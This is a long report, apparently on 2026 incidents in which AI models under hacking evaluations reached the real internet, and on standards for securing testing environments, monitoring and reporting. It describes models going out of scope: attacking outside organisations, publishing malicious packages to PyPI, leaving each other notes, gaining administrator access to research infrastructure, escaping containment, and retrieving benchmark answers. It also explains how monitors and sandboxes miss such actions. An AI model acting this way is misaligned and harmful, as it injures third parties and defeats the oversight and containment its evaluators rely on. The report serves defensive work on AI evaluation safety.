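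The average also combines two rates: how often someone left a connection open, and how often a model then used it to attack an outsider. Anthropic says Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but doesn't report how many actually had an open connection. If all of them did, a model attacked someone in 1 of every 23,500 runs with an open connection. If only 1% did, or about 1,410 runs, the rate was 1 in 235. The six known cases are compatible with either possibility. A low rate of incidents therefore can't show that misconfiguration was rare, because models may not have used most of the open connections.

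Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's rate is also below that ceiling, but the two figures measure different things. Irregular's estimate covers its most elaborate exercises and the models of several developers, while Anthropic counted runs of its own models. Irregular offers its figure to explain why the problem was hard to detect. That explanation is reasonable, but the figure is much weaker evidence that the problem was small. If Irregular ran 3,000 advanced simulations before each release and the true rate was at the ceiling, the chance of at least one incident would be about 26% for one release and about 95% over ten releases.

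AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, or about 1 in 12, is roughly two thousand times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. AISI deliberately turned internet access on, so its rate measures how often models go out of scope when they have a connection and no rules for using it, not how often evaluators leave connections open by mistake. AISI also counted any unauthorised action against real people or organisations, including opening accounts with outside services, whereas Anthropic counted unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

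The 1 in 12 figure is an average over very different models. All ten runs with unauthorised actions involved Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The result is a useful warning about what can happen when capable models have an open connection, as they do after a containment mistake, but it is not an estimate of how many testing environments are faulty.

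### Several developers behind one evaluator

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. The usual example is a building with two backup generators in the same basement. The generators protect well against mechanical breakdown, because both are unlikely to break down on the same day, but a single flood will disable both.

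The beta-factor model is a simple way to calculate this. It takes the total chance Q that one system fails and divides it into a part that affects that system alone and a part that affects all the systems at once. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the shared fraction. The chance of a shared failure is then βQ, and the chance that a particular system fails separately is (1 − β)Q. With three systems, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

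βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^3

When β is zero, only the second term remains, and it is tiny. When β is large, the first term dominates and adding more systems hardly helps.

In an invented example, three developers each have a 10% chance per year that a fault in a testing environment lets a model reach outsiders. In one version, each developer uses its own evaluator and the faults are unrelated, so β is 0. In the other, all three use the same evaluator, and β is 0.8 rather than 1 because the evaluator also builds some exercises and settings for individual customers.

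| Invented example | Three separate evaluators | One shared evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer has an incident | 27% | 13% |
| Chance that all three do | 0.1% | 8% |
| Chance that all three do, given that at least one does | 0.4% | 60% |
| Average number of developers affected per year | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Sharing an evaluator leaves the average number of affected developers about the same, but it makes a year with no incident more likely and a year in which all three developers have one about 80 times more likely. The third row matters most for interpreting the events of 2026. If three developers with unrelated evaluators all had incidents in the same year, that would be strong evidence that something was wrong across the industry. If they shared an evaluator, the second and third incidents would add little evidence beyond the first.

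Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were in the second situation. All three used Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, so their announcements about its environments should count as roughly one observation about evaluators. The Hugging Face attack, AISI's incident and Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 add three more, since Irregular had no part in them. That makes four evaluators with a failure, which is fewer than a list of every affected company would suggest but still too many to blame on one firm.

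Sharing one evaluator also has advantages. When Irregular corrected its environment, the fix applied to every customer, and it could warn OpenAI about a problem that Anthropic had discovered. Three separate evaluators might each have had to find the fault in their own environment. But Irregular withheld its report from outsiders until all the relevant customers had commented publicly.

The Next Web describes Anthropic's four incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That is a good description if the supply chain includes Anthropic as the customer, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the other's assumption about internet access. If Anthropic had hired three evaluators and skipped the same check with each, it would have had three chances to make the same mistake.

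Separate evaluators can therefore have a β well above zero. They test the same few models, often with the same software, and may all omit the same check. Frontier Security, for example, was using AISI's benchmark software when Kimi K3 found the answers, although the fault lay in Frontier's own network rules. On the systematic reading, evaluators with no business connection still have a large β because they work in similar ways. The gaps in monitoring at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI are the best evidence for this reading. However, these are only three organisations, and they are known because something went wrong there, so they may not be representative of the industry.

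### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A count of all the environments examined, including those in which the examiners found nothing wrong, would help more than another incident report. The published incidents are all failures, so they don't show how common failures are. Twenty faulty environments would be 50% of 40 examined, but only 0.5% of 4,000.

Such a count wouldn't need to be large. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that the isolated-mistake reading implies faults in 1% of environments and the systematic reading implies faults in 20%. The probability of an inspector finding no faults in 30 environments would be about 74% on the first reading and about 0.1% on the second, so that result would be close to decisive against the systematic reading. The inspector would have to choose the environments at random and from many evaluators, because 30 exercises built from one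 template provide little more evidence than one. The inspector would also have to test whether each connection was open, since looking only for attacks would miss every open connection that no model had used.

The nearest thing to a clean result so far is METR's report in August 2026 that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). This counts in favour of isolated mistakes, but it was a first scan, and Anthropic's first scan missed an incident. METR was also searching for harm, and a competent evaluator can evidently have a serious misconfiguration that causes none. The same post describes a public tool that accidentally allowed access to unpublished evaluation data. METR took the tool offline during an attack on its systems and put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. Nobody appears to have exploited it.

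Anthropic has published one figure that resembles a fault rate. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it reviewed its reinforcement learning environments and flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix. The problems included tasks that models could cheat on, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Most of these would not have let a model reach the internet, and the figure covers training environments, so it can't be applied directly to hacking tests. But it shows that faults can be common when a company produces environments faster than it can vet them, as Anthropic says it was doing that spring. Anthropic gave no number for the misconfigured sandboxes that it later found in its internal evaluations.

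Irregular could show how widespread the fault was on its own platform by publishing which scenarios had an open connection and on which dates. If only a few did, the fault was local even within Irregular. If most of the platform had one from January to July, incidents were rare more because of how the models behaved than because of the containment. METR may be able to establish part of this, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

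Searches by organisations that have not yet reported anything would also be informative. If they check their old environments and find the connections closed, the failures at Irregular, OpenAI, AISI and Frontier Security will look more like separate mistakes. If organisation after organisation finds connections that had been open for months, that will be strong evidence that the failures are systematic.

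## What a standard for building testing environments would require

After the incidents, most of the organisations involved published lists of what they would do differently. The lists overlap, and the parts of a standard for testing environments already exist across half a dozen documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI each drew lessons from their own cases in July and August 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices in October. In November the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which deals specifically with tests of hacking ability.

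Two joint efforts were meant to combine these lessons. Irregular promised an open white paper on running hacking tests securely, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular set no publication date, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, and does not appear to have published the paper by early December. On August 4, OpenAI promised to convene national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks" to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests, but it did not say the talks would produce a written standard. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a slower route, in which the institute and developers work out good practice that could later inform formal standards.

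### Before the run

OpenAI's list starts with identifying the higher-risk tests. *Securing AI testing environments* defines testing as higher-risk if the model can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or if the testers have reduced its safeguards. Almost every hacking test meets that definition, so a standard would need further levels within it. The level would also have to depend on the model. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models, so an evaluator would need to reassess a test's level for each new model, even if the test stays the same.

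The testers then write down the scope. NIST, NSA and CISA ask for instructions that clearly identify the task's limits and any rules of engagement, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The instructions have to remain true even if the containment fails. The models were told they had no internet access, which became false once someone left a connection open, and they then used that statement as a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. A list of permitted addresses, with a warning that everything else is real, would have stayed correct.

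Even a well-worded prompt is a weak barrier, as the fading effect of Anthropic's reminders suggests. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI concludes that containment should not depend on the model respecting its boundaries.

When one company builds the environment and another writes the prompt, they also have to agree on the setup. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup, assumptions and parameters with its customers, while Anthropic promises more rigorous checks on its suppliers. But the documents could easily be wrong. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open, so both might have signed a document saying it was closed. The agreement would help more if it named who must test each assumption and required a written result.

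#### Checking names

Irregular's check of its fictional company's name missed a real domain. Irregular now proposes to repeat such checks before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out to The Record that Irregular had given three possible explanations for the clash: human oversight, an obscure domain, or a domain that became relevant after the evaluation was designed. Repeating the check directly fixes only the last, and Irregular did not say which one applied.

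Evaluators could avoid most clashes with real domains by registering the fictional company's domain themselves or by using an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own an address under it. A reserved ending is safer, but the model can tell from it that the company is fake.

A thorough check of the names in an exercise would cover code repositories and package registries as well as websites. At AISI, according to the technical report that Willison quotes, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for keywords from its exercise and found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. The check would also cover what could happen if the model claimed an unused name. In the PyPI incident, a document in the exercise told employees to install a package that did not exist, and Mythos 5 published malicious code under that name. A search for clashes would not have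 flagged the name, because nobody was using it.

#### Checking connections and credentials

Anthropic says careful validation of all internet access paths before the tests would have helped to find the problem sooner. To do this, someone starts the environment exactly as the model will receive it and tries to reach the internet. The check has to cover every machine the model might reach. Anthropic's misconfiguration was on the machines that Claude accessed during the exercise, so a check from the model's starting point alone might have missed it. The check also has to cover indirect routes, such as a package server that can itself reach the internet.

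NIST, NSA and CISA go further and ask testers to attack their own controls, with both people and AI systems, before using them. They would allow AI attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, since an AI system used to check a sandbox could escape from it. They also tell designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A designer who expects this would not rely on any single barrier.

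The Australian guidance recommends short-lived passwords and keys that have limited permissions and that operators can quickly revoke. The American agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, building a fresh environment for each run and discarding it afterwards, and restricting communication between agents. OpenAI's models left each other notes in a package server that many runs shared, so a separate server for each run would have removed that channel. The notes that AISI's agents left on GitHub were outside the environment, so discarding it would not have removed them.

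#### Checking that the exercise works

AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route leads to a solution. These checks affect safety as well as test quality, because Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and the research model all attacked outsiders after failing to reach their simulated targets. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions.

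A person or a script can confirm the route by completing the exercise once. During the run, software can check that the target still responds and end the exercise if it does not. This check takes little effort and would have ended the runs in which Opus 4.6 and the research model lost their targets. It does not help when a working task is too hard for the model, but testers need some tasks like that to find the limits of the model's ability.

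### During the run

The lists all require a person or a system to monitor the test as it runs. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, and OpenAI's review covers monitoring and stop conditions (the events that end a run). NIST, NSA and CISA want a policy, written in advance, for responding to defined scenarios, software that enforces it, and a way to terminate agents quickly. The Australian guidance adds that testers should try out their emergency shutdown before they need it.

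Setting stop conditions in advance matters because people under pressure tend to find reasons to continue. When an alert on June 27 led OpenAI's investigators to ExploitGym, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. They would not have had that choice under a rule that any unexpected administrator access ends the run. Stop conditions should also cover a model's attempts to quit, since Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times and the software did not allow it.

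#### Why authorised attacks are hard to monitor

Ordinary monitoring flags most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test, because stealing a database from a simulated company can involve the same commands as stealing one from a real company.

Irregular compares the model to an insider threat, such as a malicious employee. Most security systems protect an organisation from outsiders and sometimes from its own staff, but a testing environment has to protect outsiders from a model the organisation is running. Irregular says few tools exist for this.

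Incidents are also rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 simulations of 200 actions each, or 2 million actions in total, and one simulation contains 50 out-of-scope actions. If a monitor catches all 50 and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 legitimate actions, it raises about 2,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 41 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 170 hours to read them all, while Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for the whole job. For most alarms to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 40,000 legitimate actions.

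A monitor can come much closer to that rate if it checks an action's destination rather than its type. When an exercise authorises no internet access, software can block every connection to an outside address, however innocent it looks, without having to identify the attack. This rule stops working once testers allow some internet access, because a connection to GitHub might then be a permitted download or the start of an attack on a real project. AISI's general monitoring detected Mythos 5 only because the model sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

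For such cases, evaluators need a monitor that can interpret what the model is doing. They commonly use a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this method depends on are weakening. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also adopt the agent's mistake, as in Anthropic's experiment, where a monitor caught far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer read the model's reasoning. But hiding the reasoning permanently would remove useful evidence, such as the passage in which Opus 4.7 recognised it had reached a real company. An evaluator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

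Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers quickly locked down their environments after the summer, while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. Anthropic's new live monitors are a partial counterexample, since they reliably caught the behaviour in the company's known incidents. A standard would need a harder test, such as planting harmless out-of-scope actions of a new kind and counting how many the monitors catch.

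### After the run

Live monitors miss things, so reviewers also have to read the transcripts and compare them with the network logs. The transcripts record what the model tried and believed, and the logs record which addresses its machine contacted. In the cases at Irregular, searching the logs for any outside address might have revealed the open connection even if no model had used it for an attack. Irregular is significantly expanding its manual review but says there is too much data for manual review to be enough. Software can reduce the amount to read. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

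Evaluators can only review records that they have kept. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so under a rule allowing deletion after six months, the evidence could already have been gone. OpenAI's models gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure, so the records must also be out of the model's reach. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, though it was designed for the supervised testing of AI products under European law. The software logs code versions, settings and results, and uses a short digital fingerprint of these records that no longer matches if someone changes an entry. This reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and it works only if someone keeps the published fingerprint safe.

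If something goes wrong, the testers must tell the people affected. OpenAI's review covers notification and escalation, and NIST, NSA and CISA have separate practices for notifying affected parties, government and the public. The three agencies also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an incident to the tester. Such a channel might have shortened the Hugging Face investigation, because Hugging Face knew about the attack days before it knew whose agents were responsible. Irregular wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to share transcripts and other forensic evidence, which may contain a developer's secrets and a victim's data.

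The American agencies also define a near-miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An open connection that no model used would presumably count. Near-misses are probably far more common than incidents, and recording them would help evaluators find faulty environments before anyone is harmed.

Finally, the agencies say that testers should verify and strengthen containment before they resume. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 after repairing one flaw, and the models got out through another the next day. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for longer after its own incident. It reported on October 1 that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It then resumed most of its testing.

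### Grading an environment by its weakest part

Singh and colleagues propose a way to decide how much an evaluator's evidence is worth when the evaluator meets most of these requirements but misses one or two. They assess a sandbox on fifteen dimensions, including containment, observability (whether the records capture what happened), reproducibility and network realism. A reviewer grades each dimension Strong, Moderate, Weak, Absent or Unclear. For containment, Strong requires a tested boundary and a tested means of intervening. Firewall rules that look sensible but that nobody has tested would earn Moderate at best. The paper uses words because numerical scores would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports.

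The grades apply to a specific claim. Let D be the claim, and let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would be enough on its own to invalidate the argument for D. If e(d) is the grade of dimension d, the highest grade that the claim can receive is

L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D)

This is the weakest-link rule. For this purpose an Unclear grade counts as Absent.

A hypothetical cyber range has complete transcripts and network logs, so its observability is Strong. Its reproducibility and network realism are Moderate. Evidence that its results transfer to real networks is Weak, because the range has no defenders. Containment is Unclear, because nobody has recorded whether the outside connection is closed.

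| Claim | Necessary dimensions | Highest grade for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed the exercise by the intended route | Observability (Strong), reproducibility (Moderate) | Moderate |
| The model could take over a real company's network | Observability (Strong), reproducibility (Moderate), network realism (Moderate), transfer (Weak) | Weak |
| The test could not harm outsiders | Observability (Strong), containment (Unclear) | Absent |

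A test can therefore support a claim about the model's performance without showing that it was safe to run. Testing every route out of the environment and the means of stopping the model could raise the last grade from Absent to Strong, but making the network more realistic would not improve it. The treatment of Unclear grades fits the Irregular cases especially well, because an evaluator that has not checked its connections gets no more credit than one that knows they are open.

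The rule depends on reviewers choosing the necessary dimensions honestly. Singh and colleagues say that a reviewer may not drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but where no existing standard settles which dimensions are necessary, the reviewer still has to judge. The result is also not a probability that the environment is safe, and a full set of Strong grades does not prove that it is.

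Backup controls fit the rule less easily, because it requires every dimension to hold, whereas a closed network or a live monitor may be able to stop an attack alone. The paper has the evaluator restate the claim in terms of the backup control and supply separate evidence for it. The backup gets no credit if it shares a weakness with the main control, as a monitor would if it ran on a machine that the model could take over.

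The paper applies its rule to four examples from the literature and reports no new experiments, so nobody yet knows whether independent reviewers would give the same environment the same grades. The example closest to hacking tests concerns agents that complete tasks on simulated websites. The paper grades observability and reproducibility as Strong but evidence of containment with real accounts as Absent, so success in the simulation doesn't show whether the agent would be safe with a real account.

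### Realism against isolation

Bishop and Heberlein (1996) wrote in *An Isolated Network for Research* that security researchers need an isolated network to analyse vulnerabilities and attack tools, but that isolation conflicts with the need to bring in data from the internet. AI evaluators have the same problem, except that the software they test now also looks for ways out of the isolated environment.

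Evaluators allow internet access so that models can download tools or, as Irregular argues, so that threat scenarios stay realistic. These reasons justify different amounts of access. Evaluators can install tools before the run, without letting the model contact anyone. Acting like a real attacker may involve researching employees, setting up servers and sending deceptive messages, which would reach real people on the open internet.

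Whether a test needs internet access depends on what the testers want to conclude. If a model takes over a simulated network without the internet, it has the ability. If it fails, it may only have lacked a tool that it could have found online. Isolation therefore mainly weakens the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is the claim a developer would use to justify lighter safeguards.

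A standard could require developers to run every exercise in isolation first and consider internet access only for those the model fails. This would greatly reduce exposure, but the remaining access would fall on the hardest exercises, where getting around the rules would help a model most, so those runs would need the closest monitoring.

Internet access can also make a result less valid, as it did when Kimi K3 searched for its benchmark's solutions. Real attackers can use search engines too, but the networks they target don't have published solutions.

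#### Designs between open and closed

The simplest intermediate design is a stand-in for the public software registries, like the one OpenAI's models broke through. It is still better than an open connection, since the models had to find unknown flaws to get out. But the stand-in has to be treated as part of the barrier and must not have unrestricted internet access itself.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible (a list of the only addresses the model may reach), with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Allowing whole websites can permit too much. GitHub hosts useful tools, benchmark answers and real people's projects under one address, and PyPI lets programmers upload packages as well as download them. A better gateway would permit particular actions, such as downloading a named package, and refuse uploads, new accounts and messages. Some attacks could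 still get through, because an ordinary request for a page can carry an attack on a badly built website.

AISI is building fine-grained network controls into its ranges and now requires staff to justify internet access, instead of granting it by default as it did in July. Willison, a programmer, was most surprised that AISI had been running such agents without any network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that its classifiers were off as well.

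OpenAI's review covers both requests to enable internet access and requests to lower safeguards, and a standard could limit tests that combine the two. Testers might measure a model's ability in an isolated environment with classifiers off, then study its behaviour online with blocking switched on. They would not learn exactly what a model without safeguards could do on the open internet, but for most release decisions that gap seems acceptable because the isolated test shows much of the model's ability.

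Another possibility is to imitate the outside world inside the range, with simulated employees and copies of code repositories and email services. A model could then attempt deception or a malicious upload without reaching any real person. Such an environment is expensive to build, and its realism makes it harder for a model to recognise that containment has failed. Anthropic notes that ranges commonly include realistic details, so a model cannot conclude from a realistic target alone that it has left the simulation. The environment would therefore need a reliable signal that a system belongs to the exercise, such as the address list in the prompt.

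### The Irregular exercise under these requirements

Irregular's exercise about a malicious employee is a useful test of the requirements because it failed in several ways. The company name matched a real domain, the connection was open, the prompt did not forbid other targets, and nobody noticed the attacks for months. The table compares it with two incidents that had different causes.

| Requirement | Irregular's exercise | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | AISI's range test |
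|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | Only if it found the obscure domain | No effect | Only if it covered GitHub projects |
| Agreement on setup | Only if someone had to test the connection | No effect, since OpenAI ran the test itself | No effect, since AISI intended the access |
| Test of every network path | Would have caught the fault | Unlikely, since the flaws were unknown | No effect, since AISI intended the access |
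| Clear scope in the prompt | Would probably have reduced the attacks | Uncertain | Would probably have reduced the out-of-scope actions |
| Live monitoring with power to block | Would have stopped the first outside connection | Could have alerted staff before the breach | Could have flagged or blocked actions sooner |
| Review of transcripts and logs | Would have found the attacks afterwards | Could have exposed the early notes and internet access | Would have found the actions afterwards |

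Of these measures, only the network test would have caught the fault before any model started, without relying on luck or the model's cooperation. It would also have caught the other incidents in Irregular's environments, whereas a name check could have protected only one company. Live monitoring would have been a good second safeguard, because a connection to an outside address was enough to show that something was wrong.

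In Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3, the result of a network test on the sandbox would have depended on how carefully someone performed it. Someone who tried a few random websites could have concluded that the sandbox was closed and missed the gap that trying GitHub would have revealed.

The Hugging Face attack would have been the hardest incident for a checklist to prevent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models circumvented controls meant to isolate them. A tester who checked every known route on July 7 could have found them all closed, and the models would still have got out on July 8 through unknown flaws. Separate package servers, firm stop conditions and a proper investigation of the notes in May could have interrupted the sequence earlier, but they would not have removed those flaws. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could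 prevent most incidents like its own, but expects that this may stop being true as models become stronger, as had already happened at OpenAI by July.

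## Existing standards for measuring, reporting and giving access

Developers can already draw on several documents when they measure a model's ability, report the results or give outsiders access. Almost all are voluntary, and most appeared before the incidents of summer 2026 became public. They cover results and access in much more detail than the safety of the test environment.

### Measuring hacking ability

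The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The most relevant to hacking tests is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes how members test models and what they conclude from the results. Members often test a model before and after adding safeguards, and again as close to release as possible. The report recommends combining evidence from several tests, because one result is rarely enough to show whether a model has become dangerous.

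The report does not set a number of attempts, a token budget or a list of permitted tools. It acknowledges that, as a result, developers use different prompts, tools and extra training to get the best performance out of a model, which makes their results difficult to compare. Developers also choose different tests. The report gives a partial list of nine public benchmarks that members have cited. Seven of them were cited by only one member, and Cybench was the only one that both Anthropic and Meta cited.

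The two companies also test for different things. Each has published a safety framework for managing severe risks from its models. A framework sets thresholds, which are levels of ability or harm that trigger further assessment or stronger safeguards, and developers choose tests that can show whether a model has crossed them. The forum's report compares members' thresholds for hacking as of January 2026.

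Anthropic set its threshold at the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Examples included finding new flaws and combining them into an attack, developing complex malware, and breaking into networks on a large scale undetected. Meta named three outcomes. In the first, a model takes over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. In the second, it finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from scams.

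Meta's engineers could test for its first outcome fairly directly by building a test network of fully patched machines with multi-factor login and seeing whether the model takes it over. Anthropic's threshold requires more judgement, because someone has to decide when help with an attack becomes significant. The companies could also reach different conclusions about the same model. A model that helped a skilled person write complex malware but couldn't complete an attack alone might cross Anthropic's threshold and none of Meta's, while one that ran scams on a huge scale might cross only Meta's.

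Neither company's threshold specifies test conditions, such as the number of attempts or whether the model has internet access. Anthropic addressed part of this separately in August 2026, when it asked its testers to make commitments on sandboxing.

Government guidance is more general. In 2025, NIST outlined a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI, which it intended to submit to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. NIST planned a high-level framework to help organisations choose suitable tests, and decided against prescribing methods because they were changing too quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models. Existing international standards are broader still. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC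 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories in any field.

The government institutes have gone into more detail. Their international network (NAAIMES), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). AISI expects the agreed practices to make evaluations easier to compare. The document covers only automated evaluations, but these should include many capture-the-flag tasks.

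### How test conditions change a score

An invented example shows why test conditions matter. A developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 30 of them, has a 20% chance of solving each of another 40 on any attempt, and never solves the remaining 30. With one attempt per task, it is expected to solve 30 + 40 × 0.2 = 38 tasks, a score of 38%.

The developer could instead allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of solving each of the 40 harder tasks rises from 20% to

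1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%

and the expected score rises to about 66%, although the model is exactly the same.

Internet access can change the score too. Suppose it lets the model solve 20 of the 30 impossible tasks, 10 by downloading a missing tool and 10 by looking up a published solution. With one attempt per task, the score would rise from 38% to 58%. Only half of that increase, the half from downloading tools, would reflect hacking ability.

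A rival developer has a weaker model. It always solves 20 tasks, solves another 40 in one attempt in ten, and never solves the remaining 40. Internet access would help it with the same 20 tasks.

| Invented example | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no internet | 38% | 24% |
| Ten attempts, no internet | 66% | 46% |
| One attempt, with internet | 58% | 44% |

The stronger model scores higher whenever both developers test under the same conditions. But if its developer allows one attempt without internet access, while the other developer allows either ten attempts or internet access, the weaker model gets the higher published score. Someone comparing the two scores would conclude that the weaker model was more dangerous.

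None of these conditions suits every purpose. Ten attempts may be a better guide to what a patient criminal could do, while one attempt is more useful to a defender who wants to know how often a single attack would succeed. Readers can't convert one score into the other without more detail. A model that always solves the same 66 tasks and never solves the rest would also score 66% with ten attempts, but it would still score 66% with one.

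### Reporting the conditions

The most detailed proposal for reporting is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The current version covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

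STREAM asks a developer to explain what threat the test addresses and what result would show that a model does or does not have the dangerous ability. The developer must also state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, how testers got the best performance out of the model, and the number of runs. Results should include typical or best scores, a measure of uncertainty, and scores under alternative conditions. For interpretation, STREAM asks how much time the developer had to consider the results before release, what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether anyone involved notably disagreed.

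In the invented example, a report that followed STREAM would state the number of attempts. It would probably also disclose the internet access, although no checklist item mentions it by name. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to extend STREAM to hacking tests. A hacking version would need explicit items on internet access, the token budget and whether the model captured the flag by the intended route.

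Some of these details could help criminals. STREAM lets developers leave sensitive information out of the public report if they give it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. This is a sensible compromise, although readers then have to trust the third party's judgement.

STREAM's main limitation is that it covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could satisfy every item by fully describing a poor test. There is also no clear public sign that any developer has adopted STREAM, so its effect on reports is unknown.

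### The case against uniform tests

There are good reasons not to require every developer to run the same tests in the same way, even if scores from different conditions can't be compared. Tests have to match the harm a developer is worried about. For example, a simulated corporate network suits Meta's first threshold but would provide little evidence about scams.

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report describes two ways that tests also go out of date. Models can become so good at a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them, or they can learn the answers from benchmark material in their training data. Both could happen sooner with a compulsory test, since every developer would have a reason to prepare for it. AISI's expert-level exercises went from unsolvable to mostly solved within about a year, faster than many standards bodies could revise a rule.

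However, developers can report different tests in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which set out what researchers should report about a clinical trial. Trials of a vaccine and a heart drug measure different things, but readers of both can find out how many patients took part and how the researchers assigned them to treatments. A report on a hacking test could likewise state the number of attempts, whatever the exercise.

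Uniform reporting answers the objection well, but it solves only part of the problem. Readers would know that scores of 38% and 46% came from different conditions, but not which model was stronger. Developers could solve much of the remaining problem by also running a small set of shared tasks under fixed conditions and replacing them regularly. They could still design all their other tests as they liked.

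There is also no agreement on how uniform the reports should be. Participants at an event that AISI reported on thought templates could help third-party evaluators, but left open how flexible the templates should be, because evaluations vary so widely. A rigid template would include many items that don't apply to a particular test, while a loose one would let developers leave out the most important details.

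### What outside evaluators get to see

An outside evaluator can only measure what the developer gives it access to. An August 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes for third-party assessments. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with the evaluator's own methods. Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A firm that supplies exercises, as Irregular did, is at least partly supplementing the developer's work, so someone else would still have to confirm that the exercises are sound.

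The forum says evaluators need rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and good security. But it says its report describes current practice "rather than prescribed standards", and it leaves developers to decide when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply to involve them. A developer that gave an evaluator two days and little information could still claim to follow the report.

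AEF-1 is closer to a standard in form. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, wrote it to set minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and have enough technical access to assess whatever it is evaluating.

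Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist has serious gaps. For example, it covers whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer pending. He notes that in one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

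The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites three early adopters of AEF-1: METR, the research lab Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. All three are evaluators, and Irregular is not among them. Evaluators can disclose their own conflicts of interest, but they depend on developers for access, so adoption by evaluators alone can't guarantee that the standard's access requirements are met.

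#### Three levels of access

The term "sufficient" access is vague. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that involves. To make such terms more precise, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

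| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
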